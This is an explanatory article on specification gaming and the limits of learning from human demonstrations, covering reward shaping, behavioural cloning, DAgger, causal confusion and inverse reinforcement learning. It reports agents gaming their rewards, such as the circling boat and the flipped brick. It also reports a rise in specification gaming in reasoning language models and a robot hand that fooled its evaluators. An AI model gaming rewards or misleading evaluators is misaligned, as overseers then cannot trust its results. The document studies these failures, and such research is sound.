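# Specification gaming and the limits of learning from human demonstrations in reinforcement learning

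## What is specification gaming, and why teach by demonstration?

In systems that learn by pursuing an objective, specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, who had gathered about 60 examples by then. They compared it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and gets the mark without learning anything. When the objective is a numerical reward, researchers often call the behaviour reward hacking. It also occurs in newer systems. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) found that reinforcement learning meant to improve reasoning raised the rate of specification gaming by 32%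 to 170% in four pairs of language models.

Designers can convey a task by writing a rule that scores behaviour, or by having people demonstrate the task or judge attempts at it. Using human data seemed to offer a way to avoid specification gaming because designers would not have to write the rule. However, agents that copy people repeat their mistakes, and agents trained on a reward learned from people exploit the errors in that reward.

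### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Most of the known cases come from reinforcement learning, in which a program, the agent, improves by trial and error at collecting a numerical reward. The agent acts in an environment, which may be a video game, a simulated table with bricks on it or a real road. At each step it receives a description of the current situation, the state *s*, and picks an action *a*. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function *r*(*s*, *a*) gives the agent a number. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks actions: π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. Adding up the rewards along a whole run gives the return:

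return = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Training changes the policy to increase its average return. The designers' intentions affect that return only through the reward function they wrote and the environment they chose.

### A flipped brick and a circling boat

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The state contained the angles and speeds of nine joints and the positions of both bricks. Each action set the speed of each joint, and a run lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward was 1 for a finished stack and 0 for anything else. The agent learned nothing from this reward on the full task, because random movement almost never produces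 a stack. So the researchers added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping. One version gave 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for lifting it at least 3 cm above the table.

Popov and colleagues had calculated one of the intermediate rewards, for grasping, from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the agent flipped the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face when the arm was not touching the brick. Placing the red brick on the blue one raises that face, but turning the red brick upside down also raises it and is much easier, so the agent did that. A fuller specification would also require the red brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue brick, conditions that are obvious to a person and easy to leave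 out.

The algorithm could learn to stack despite the flip, and Popov and colleagues went on to train policies that stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 random starts. One of their remedies resembled teaching by demonstration. They started each run from a point partway through a successful run by a controller they had trained earlier, though a person could have supplied that run instead. From there, the agent could learn from a reward given only for a finished stack, which removed the risk of designing intermediate rewards badly.

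The boat comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a racing game, CoastRunners, that the company's researchers used to test learning algorithms. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no points directly for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and drove in a wide circle timed to hit each one as it came back. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20% more than human players. Krakovna and colleagues class the targets as a shaping reward, which is a fair description of their effect. But the reward was the game's own score, not a faulty formula written at OpenAI. That score had presumably worked well enough for human players because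 they already knew that the point of a race is to finish it.

Rudner and Toner (2021) offer useful terms for such cases in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. The ideal specification is what the designer wants (for the boat, a fast finish), the design specification is what the designer builds into the system (the game score), and the revealed specification is what the system does (circling in the lagoon). The design specification includes the environment as well as the reward. In another of DeepMind's examples, a simulated robot that was supposed to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's physics allowed. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) sort cases by whether the flaw is in the reward or is a loophole in the environment, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy.

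### Why stronger optimisers make it worse, and when they are welcome

A weak learning algorithm can hide a bad specification. If the reward is slightly wrong, the policy with the highest return may be a strange, intricate one that only a good algorithm will find. A weaker algorithm finds a more ordinary policy, which is often closer to what the designer meant. Krakovna and colleagues concluded that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

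Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested this in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each, they defined a true reward, a measure of what the designer wants that the agent never sees. They then trained agents on nine flawed substitutes for these rewards and made the agents stronger, mainly by making their neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, and the substitute was a high average speed. Small networks merged the cars, which slowed the motorway traffic a little, while large networks stopped the joining cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because cars already on the motorway greatly outnumbered those trying to join, but the stopped cars made no progress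 on their journeys.

Five of the nine substitutes led to a fall in true reward. In four of those five, the fall was sudden, and the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once it passed some threshold of capability. The other four substitutes did not lower true reward. In the Atari game, for instance, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better and also scored more points, because they passed more checkpoints. Extra capability therefore lowers true reward only where the flawed reward and the true one diverge at high levels of performance, and a designer who has watched only weak agents may have no warning of this.

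The same kind of search makes reinforcement learning useful. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, DeepMind's David Silver recalled that Go players learn from a young age to play that move only on the third or fourth line. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. According to *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), professional commentators first thought it was a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

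AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win, so an unforeseen way of winning was good news. Krakovna and colleagues place move 37 and the flipped brick on the same spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Strangeness alone isn't enough, since the commentators found move 37 strange too. The move also shows a limit of teaching by example. AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. According to Google, a program that only reproduced human play would choose move 37 about once in ten thousand tries.

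### Showing and judging instead of writing

People can often do a task, or judge whether someone else has done it, without being able to write down what it consists of. Driving is the standard example of a task that is easy to demonstrate. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives an example of one that is easy to judge, a backflip by a simulated robot. The researchers spent two hours writing a reward function that multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a weighted mix of height, motor effort and backward travel. It produced an inelegant backflip. The robot learned a more graceful one after an evaluator spent less than an hour picking the better of two video clips, about 900 times.

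OpenAI had already suggested both remedies for the boat, without an experiment to test them. Nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the course, so an agent that copied people would try to finish too. A very small amount of human feedback might also have stopped the circling.

Teaching by demonstration requires somebody who can do the task. Rudner and Toner point out that designers often want machines to operate at a speed, scale or complexity that no person can manage. People can judge more tasks than they can demonstrate. For example, they can recognise when a machine does a good backflip, even if they could never control its body well enough to make it do one.

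### Three ways to learn from people

Behavioural cloning turns the task into a prediction problem. Researchers record a demonstrator, who may be a person or another agent standing in for one, and split each recording (a demonstration) into pairs: a state, and the action the demonstrator took in it. Training looks for the policy that minimises the log loss over all the pairs:

loss(π) = − Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

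If the policy gives the demonstrator's action a probability of 0.9, that pair adds 0.11 to the loss; at a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The formula contains no reward, and the agent does not need to act in the environment while it trains. Cloning can reproduce the demonstrator's mistakes. It can also suffer from compounding error, in which small copying mistakes grow as each one leads the agent into less familiar situations, and from causal confusion, in which the policy relies on a feature that correlates with the right action in the data but does not cause it.

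Inverse reinforcement learning goes after the demonstrator's goal. Researchers look for a reward function that would explain the behaviour and then train an agent on it in the ordinary way. The usual assumption, which *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, is that the demonstrator's policy is the best possible one for some unknown reward. A candidate reward *r* then has to satisfy

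average return of the demonstrator under r ≥ average return of π under r, for every policy π

Many different rewards are consistent with the demonstrations, so the method needs a rule for choosing among them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the problem in 2000, proposed a maximum margin rule, which chooses the reward that puts the demonstrator's return furthest ahead of any alternative's. The size of the rewards needs a cap, since doubling them all doubles the margin. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Ng suggested another approach for rewards that are weighted sums of measurable features, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb. The agent only has to match the demonstrator's discounted total for each feature, so nobody has to determine the weights.

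Ng and Russell argued for learning a reward from demonstrations, rather than copying the policy directly, because a reward is often a much more compact description of behaviour. "Get to the exit" replaces a long list of turns, and it still makes sense in a building where the turns are different. The danger is that the method can infer a reward that fits every demonstration but is still wrong.

Reward learning from preference comparisons needs no demonstrations. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips of the agent's own behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a number to every step of a clip, and adding these up gives the clip a total, *R*. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise choices, turns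 two totals into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Suppose clip A has a total of 2 and clip B a total of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Training minimises the log loss on the answers people gave. This comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B, in which case training shifts the totals in B's favour. Only the gap between the totals matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo ratings determines the predicted chance that one beats the other.

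People also sometimes press the wrong button. With a gap of 10, the plain formula gives one answer a probability of nearly 100%, so a single mistake by the evaluator would add 10 to the loss. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which keeps every prediction between 5% and 95% and reduces the loss from that mistake to about 3. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) still fits its reward model with the plain formula.

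While people continue to compare clips, the agent trains by ordinary reinforcement learning to maximise the reward model's output. Specification gaming can return at this point, because the agent can game the learned reward. In overoptimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. In reward misidentification, the reward model predicts people's judgements well, even on comparisons it has not seen, but an agent that optimises it behaves badly. The judgements themselves can also be wrong, as when a robot hand fooled its evaluators into thinking it had grasped an object.

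## Why does a copying agent repeat mistakes and add its own?

Behavioural cloning uses no reward, so it cannot game one. Its mistakes come partly from the demonstrator and partly from the copying itself.

### Inherited mistakes

Suppose a driver passes the same junction 100 times, taking the correct turn 90 times and a wrong one 10 times. If the cloned policy gives the correct turn a probability of p, its log loss over the 100 pairs is

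loss(p) = − 90 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest where 90/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 0.9 and an average loss of 0.33 per pair. A policy that took the correct turn 99% of the time would drive better, but its average loss would be 0.47, because each wrong turn in the data would add 4.6 to the total. Training therefore moves the policy towards the driver's error rate, and more recordings of the same driver only bring it closer to that rate. On a route with ten such junctions, the driver and the policy would each have a 35% chance of making no wrong turn.

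The same is true of whole runs. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024) explain in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, minimising log loss amounts to maximum likelihood estimation of the demonstrator's behaviour from start to finish, for any demonstrator policy, good or bad. Designers can remove some random mistakes by making the agent always take its most probable action. This works at this junction, where that action is the correct turn, but not where the driver usually goes wrong. Language models copy common falsehoods from human text for the same reason.

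*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the demonstrator's skill matters. Six people controlled a simulated robot arm remotely, and each recorded 50 demonstrations of every task. Two were experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"). In the Can task, the arm moves a drinks can from one bin to another. In Square, it fits a square nut over a rod, which takes more precision. The researchers compared plain cloning, in which the policy sees only the current state, with a recurrent network that also carries a memory of earlier steps. The table gives the percentage of test runs that succeeded.

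| Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from worse operators | 56.7 | 92.0 | 22.0 | 39.3 |
| 100 from okay operators | 72.0 | 95.3 | 27.3 | 45.3 |
| 100 from better operators | 83.3 | 99.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 76.0 | 100.0 | 46.7 | 73.3 |

On the Square task, plain cloning succeeded more than twice as often when trained on the better operators' data as when trained on the worse operators' data. Adding the worse demonstrations to the better ones doubled the data but lowered plain cloning's success on both tasks. The same addition improved the recurrent network's performance, so weak demonstrations are not always harmful. A likely reason for the difference is that people act partly on what they have just been doing, which a policy given only the current state cannot represent.

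The weaker operators were also slower and may have used different strategies, so these gaps don't measure copied mistakes alone. In a cleaner test, a single operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one putting the can in the bin and one throwing it outside. A policy that matched this data exactly would fail about half the time. Plain cloning succeeded in 64% of runs and the recurrent network in 70%. Mandlekar and colleagues also tried methods that received a reward for each success, which could in principle have learned which half of the data to ignore. The best of these methods succeeded in 75% of runs.

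Copying several people can also produce actions that none of them would take. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a policy that outputs the average of their actions drives straight into it. Mandlekar and colleagues found that policies trained on the data from all six operators did much worse when they output a single action instead of a probability distribution over actions. On Transport, a task for two robot arms, the success rate fell by 58% in relative terms.

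Recent methods try to separate good data from bad automatically. *Learning from the Best* (2026) ranks demonstrations by how smooth the movement is and trains only on the top of the list. On the Transport task, keeping 50 of the 300 demonstrations improved success by 16%. *Good in Bad (GiB)*, an algorithm by Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), discards only the subtasks it identifies as faulty within a demonstration, since an untrained person often does most of a task well. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) gives less weight in training to the stretches where a demonstrator fumbles before trying again. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the demonstrators' skill is unknown and varies widely, from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale of expertise. The method performed about as well as training on only the optimal demonstrations, even when every demonstrator was poor (0.05 to 0.15).

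Most of these methods need a stand-in for quality, which can be wrong just as a written reward can. *CUPID* (2025) found that intuitive measures of quality sometimes gave worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. Its method trains a policy, tests it, and estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the result. When *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) applied this method to the six operators' data, the demonstrations people considered best were not necessarily the ones that helped the policy most. However, the method needs a score for each test run, so designers again have to specify what counts as success.

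### Compounding error

Even a policy cloned from a perfect demonstrator will sometimes pick the wrong action. When a driving policy steers slightly wrong, the car ends up somewhere the demonstrator never drove, where the policy has no examples and is more likely to err again. In an ordinary prediction task such as labelling photographs, by contrast, a mistake on one photograph has no effect on the next.

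Take a policy that makes an error on 1% of steps while it is on the demonstrator's path, and suppose that it never finds its way back after the first one. The chance that it is still on the path after t steps is 0.99ᵗ. Over a run of 100 steps, the average number of steps spent off course is

Σ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) = 100 − 62.8 ≈ 37

If the agent corrected each error immediately, the average would be 100 × 0.01 = 1. The two policies have the same error rate on the demonstrations, so a test on held-out demonstrations could not distinguish them.

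Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Let J(π) be the total cost of a run of T steps under policy π, with a cost between 0 and 1 for each step, and let π* be the demonstrator's policy. If the learner picks a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε, measured in the states that the demonstrator visits, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

One factor of T comes from the chance of an error somewhere in the run, which is at most Tε. The other comes from the cost of that error, which can extend to every remaining step. For an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed 100. The quadratic growth is clearer at an error rate of 0.1%, where a policy that cannot recover spends an average of 4.9 steps off course in a run of 100 steps and 18.8 in a run of 200. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the time off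 course. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost grows with the square of the length.

Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects training data in the states that the learner reaches:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
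2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states.
4. Add these pairs to all the earlier data, train a new policy on everything, and go back to step 2.

After enough rounds, the data covers the states that the learner's own mistakes lead to. For a policy with error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues prove that

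J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert in the example above could put the car back on course at once, u would be 1 and the bound on the extra cost would be 1 instead of 37. If nobody can recover from an error, as when a car has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than before.

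Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A person demonstrated the steering. Training on more of the person's laps didn't help, because the laps were all alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of each move. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed Mario right up against one. The cloned Mario often got stuck against obstacles, and with DAgger it learned to get free.

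DAgger still copies the expert's mistakes, and it needs an expert that can choose actions for the states a half-trained policy reaches. This is easy for a planning program but harder for a human driver, who would have to say how to steer a car that is already skidding.

### When does the length of the task matter?

The quadratic bound long supported the view that cloning is unsuited to long tasks unless an expert is on hand. Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with log loss can do much better. For a demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same state, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

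J(π*) − J(π) ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula, J is a total reward, so the left side is how far the learner falls short of the demonstrator. R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the task doesn't appear in the formula. With a million candidate policies and 14,000 demonstrations, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the learner falls short by at most about 1% of R, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000.

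The proof counts whole runs instead of steps. Until the learner first disagrees with the demonstrator, the two have followed the same path, so the chance that they disagree at some point in the run is the same whichever of them is acting. A run with a disagreement loses at most R, so the bound depends on how often a trained policy disagrees with the demonstrator somewhere in a run. The policy with a 1% error rate would do so in 63% of 100-step runs, but it would also have contradicted about 63% of the demonstrations it was trained on, and log loss penalises that heavily. Ross and Bagnell's bound covers the worst case for a given error rate per step, whereas Foster and colleagues' bound covers the worst case for a policy fitted to n complete demonstrations. Such a policy cannot have errors scattered thinly over nearly every run.

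The result depends on three conditions. First, the demonstrator's policy must be among the candidates. Second, the total reward must not grow with the length of the task. If each step can earn a reward of 1, R equals the length and the bound grows in proportion to it. Third, the policy must use the same parameters at every step, as nearly all neural network policies do. A learner that fits a separate policy for each step has a larger |Π| for longer tasks, and if there is also a reward at every step, the bound again grows quadratically with length. In such cases, consulting an expert as DAgger does can still help.

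Some demonstrators behave unpredictably, such as a person who takes a wrong turn 10% of the time. With such a demonstrator, the shortfall shrinks as 1/√n instead of 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes about four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length.

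Foster and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theory. The team cloned an expert trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot and on the Atari game BeamRider, using runs of different lengths. As runs got longer, the shortfall relative to total reward stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly for the game. They also prove that under their conditions no method that consults the expert can improve on log-loss cloning in every case. DAgger's success with the kart probably doesn't contradict this, because the first condition very likely failed there. The kart's policy was a linear function of the pixels in a 25-by-19 image, which probably could not represent a person's steering.

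### Why continuous actions are harder

Robots usually choose from a continuous range of actions, such as joint speeds or steering angles, and their copying errors can grow much faster. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) study systems that appear to tolerate errors, because the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. The expert is deterministic and smooth, so small changes in the state lead to small changes in the action. They prove that in some of these systems, any smooth, deterministic learner makes errors when performing the task that are exponentially larger, in the length of the task, than its errors on the demonstrations. For a sense of scale, a deviation of 1 millimetre that grows by 10% at each step reaches nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

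The danger comes from the learner's own corrections. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert's corrections keep its own system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrations. Any smooth policy that matches them well destabilises one of the systems. In that system, the policy reacts to a small deviation by making it larger, then reacts to the larger one. In a simulation built on this proof, sending no commands led to larger errors at first but eventually did better than every learned policy.

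This does not contradict Foster and colleagues, whose argument depends on the learner and the demonstrator choosing exactly the same action. A policy can learn to press the same button as the expert every time, but it cannot learn to output exactly the same steering angle. With continuous actions, the chance of some disagreement in a run is therefore essentially 100%, however small the disagreements are, and the bound becomes uninformative. The quadratic bound fails for the same reason, since ε is also the chance of choosing a different action. Neither bound takes into account how the system responds to a slightly wrong action, which is what matters when actions are continuous.

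Simchowitz and colleagues' result for stable systems applies to any method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including cloning and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction with the environment. It covers only some kinds of policy, however, and excludes two techniques common in robotics. In action chunking, the policy picks a sequence of several actions and carries them out without looking at the state in between. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action. In the simulation, diffusion policies did better than plain cloning, and chunking improved them further. But if the system is unstable when left alone, every policy learned only from ordinary demonstrations has exponential error in the worst case.

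*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that two common practices prevent the exponential growth, each in different circumstances. The first, action chunking, works for systems that are stable when left alone. During a chunk, the policy doesn't react to its own deviations, so the system has time to damp them out before the next decision. Many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller holds the arm to whatever position the policy commands.

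The second practice is for systems that would be unstable without the expert's control. Researchers add random noise to the expert's actions during some of the recordings, so that the data includes small deviations and the expert's responses to them. The impossibility result for unstable systems does not apply because the noise changes the data. Like DAgger, this practice shows the learner how to recover, but nobody has to watch the learner or label its mistakes. On a simulated running robot, enough noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, those methods could do worse than noise, partly because the half-trained policies behaved so badly that the states they reached were of little use.

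### Causal confusion

Compounding error begins with an action that is slightly or occasionally wrong, but a cloned policy can also be right on nearly every recorded step for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies. Policy A's input shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B's input is the same, but with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driving well, but on the road only B brakes for pedestrians. A has learned to brake when the brake light is on, because the light is an excellent predictor of braking in the recordings. When A is driving, the light stays off until A brakes, so A never receives the signal it relies on to start braking.

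Testing on held-out demonstrations cannot reveal the problem, because the light and the brake go together in those recordings too. That correlation fails only when the learner's actions replace the demonstrator's. Causal confusion therefore results from distribution shift and, oddly, giving the policy more information can make it perform worse.

De Haan and colleagues looked for this symptom in five tasks: MountainCar, in which a weak engine must drive a car out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two policies with the same network design and demonstrations. One received the ordinary input, and the other also received the demonstrator's previous action, which appeared in the Atari games as a small number in the corner of the screen. Both reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. With more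 data, the policies without the extra input approached the expert's reward, while those with it needed far more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the policy with the extra input predicted held-out actions better than the other policy but played worse.

The researchers had planted the misleading cue in these tasks, but they found the same pattern where no cue had been planted, in earlier results by Dequan Wang and colleagues on driving in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A policy given the car's recent path predicted the held-out data better than one without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove only a little over half as far and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

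To find out which inputs matter, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. Hopper has 14 inputs, which gives 16,384 subsets. They then tried different subsets in the environment and used each run's total reward to work out which inputs to keep. On MountainCar and Hopper, this identified the true causes after tens of runs. It also recovered most of the lost performance in the Atari games, where a network first had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers. However, this version needs a reward, which cloning was meant to do without. In a second version, they instead asked an expert about the states where the choice of subset most changed the action. This needed far fewer questions than DAgger on MountainCar and Hopper, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

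### The agent that repeats its last action

The previous action was a natural cue to plant, because people's actions tend to continue. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a driver waiting at a red light, who brakes at every step until the light turns green, then accelerates at every step. If the recording has 200 steps, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right on 199 of them, or 99.5%, but on the road it would stay at the light for ever. A policy can learn to do this even if it isn't given the previous action, because it can use two consecutive camera frames to work out how the car is moving, and from that what the driver just did.

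Wen and colleagues tested for this copycat problem in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' speeds, so a policy needed at least two consecutive observations to know how the robot was moving. Then they measured how well a small network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with about an eighth of the prediction error on Hopper. Some cloned robots never moved from rest, and a two-legged walker fell because one knee kept repeating the same movement.

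Their remedy adds a second network, trained to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and trains the policy to prevent this. Removing everything about the previous action would also remove much of what the policy needs to choose the next one, because the two are usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the current action, so the policy only has to remove information about the previous action that the current one doesn't provide. On the walker, this raised the average reward from 592 to 1,296, compared with the expert's 2,428. DAgger came closer to the expert, reaching 2,170 with 1,000 expert queries.

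*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) took up the case of camera images, where the earlier improvement was small. When a pedestrian steps into the road, a copycat driver brakes late or not at all, although its error is low on both the training and the held-out data. The paper's policy gets its information about the past from a separate network trained to predict how the demonstrator's action changes from one step to the next. Repeating the last action doesn't help with that prediction, which depends on whatever made the demonstrator do something new. The policy did better than earlier remedies in a driving simulator.

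These results suggest leaving the past out of the input, but Mandlekar and colleagues' recurrent networks, which remember earlier steps, usually beat plain cloning. Both findings are plausible, because the past contains shortcuts as well as information that the policy needs, such as what stage the task has reached. Mandlekar and colleagues also added joint positions and speeds to the input of policies that already received the exact positions of objects. Success rates fell by between 49% and 88% in relative terms, perhaps because the policies overfitted to information that the tasks did not require.

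Newer policies can have the opposite fault and depend too little on their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that older policies, which output a single best guess, still depended on their past actions more than the demonstrators did, while diffusion policies depended on them 10 to 100 times less than the demonstrators did. Their remedy is therefore the reverse of Wen and colleagues'. They train the policy to predict its past actions along with its future ones, so that it retains information about them. In their tests, this roughly tripled the success rate of diffusion policies with a long history. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) re-examined the method and found that it did not always help. Part of the gain came from another design choice, training the image-processing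 part of the network on short histories and then freezing it. According to *BPP* (2026), adding past observations still often harms robot policies, which can pick up other false patterns from a long history besides copying the last action.

Sometimes the recordings omit the influence that misleads the agent. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the example of an airline whose experts set a profit margin, but whose records contain only the final ticket price, which also depends on operating costs that the experts did not know at the time. If those costs also affect earlier entries in the records, a cloned policy learns to predict them and copies their effect as if it were part of the experts' judgement. Even unlimited data does not remove this bias. The paper's method can correct it if the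 hidden influence adds to the recorded action and fades after a known number of steps, because records from before that point are related to the current situation but not to the current hidden influence. Without such assumptions, it is generally impossible to tell from recordings alone how much of a recorded action the experts chose.

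## Can a goal be read off from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a person's goal from their behaviour. An agent that inferred where a driver was trying to go could learn from someone who sometimes gets lost and still take the right road. However, the same driving is consistent with many goals, and with many more if the driver may have made mistakes.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

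A reward function that gives zero for every action in every state fits any demonstrations, because every policy then has a return of zero and the demonstrator's is as good as any other. An agent trained on this reward could do anything. Ng and Russell's maximum margin rule rejects the all-zero reward because that reward does not rank the demonstrator's policy above any alternative, but other ambiguities are harder to remove. For example, doubling a reward never changes which policy is best, and neither does adding the same constant to every step when all runs have the same length.

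Potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns each state *s* a number Φ(s), the state's potential. Each step's reward then gains the discounted potential of the next state, s′, and loses the potential of the current one:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a run, these changes cancel except for −Φ(s₀), provided that the run never ends or ends in a state with a potential of zero. For example, the first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second subtracts Φ(s₁), which is discounted to γΦ(s₁). Every policy's return from a given starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

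*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with three states. An agent starts in s₀ and can go to s₂ either directly or through s₁. The table adds numbers to the example, using a discount factor of 0.9 and potentials of 10 for s₁ and 0 for the other two states.

| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from s₀ to s₂ | 5 | 5 |
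| Step from s₀ to s₁ | 0 | 9 |
| Step from s₁ to s₂ | 8 | −2 |
| Return of the direct route | 5 | 5 |
| Return of the route through s₁ | 0 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 9 − 0.9 × 2 = 7.2 |

The agent goes through s₁ under both rewards, so nobody watching it could tell which one it has. Under the original reward, it goes there to collect 8 when it leaves. Under the shaped reward, it is rewarded for reaching s₁ and loses 2 when it leaves.

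Shifting reward between the possible outcomes of a single action also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by potential-based shaping, this kind of redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number. Behaviour usually leaves more ambiguity, because a perfect demonstrator reveals only which policy is best, not how the others compare.

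Much of this ambiguity is harmless if the agent will work in the environment where the demonstrations took place. It matters when the environment or the discount factor changes, although demonstrations gathered under several dynamics can narrow the range of possible goals.

### How maximum-entropy methods choose a reward

Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning in 2008. It prefers what *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, calls the "least-committal" reward consistent with the demonstrations. Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Many distributions over possible runs would match the demonstrator's feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng's approach requires, and the method takes the most evenly spread of them. In an environment without chance events, this distribution has the form

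P(run) ∝ exp(return of the run)

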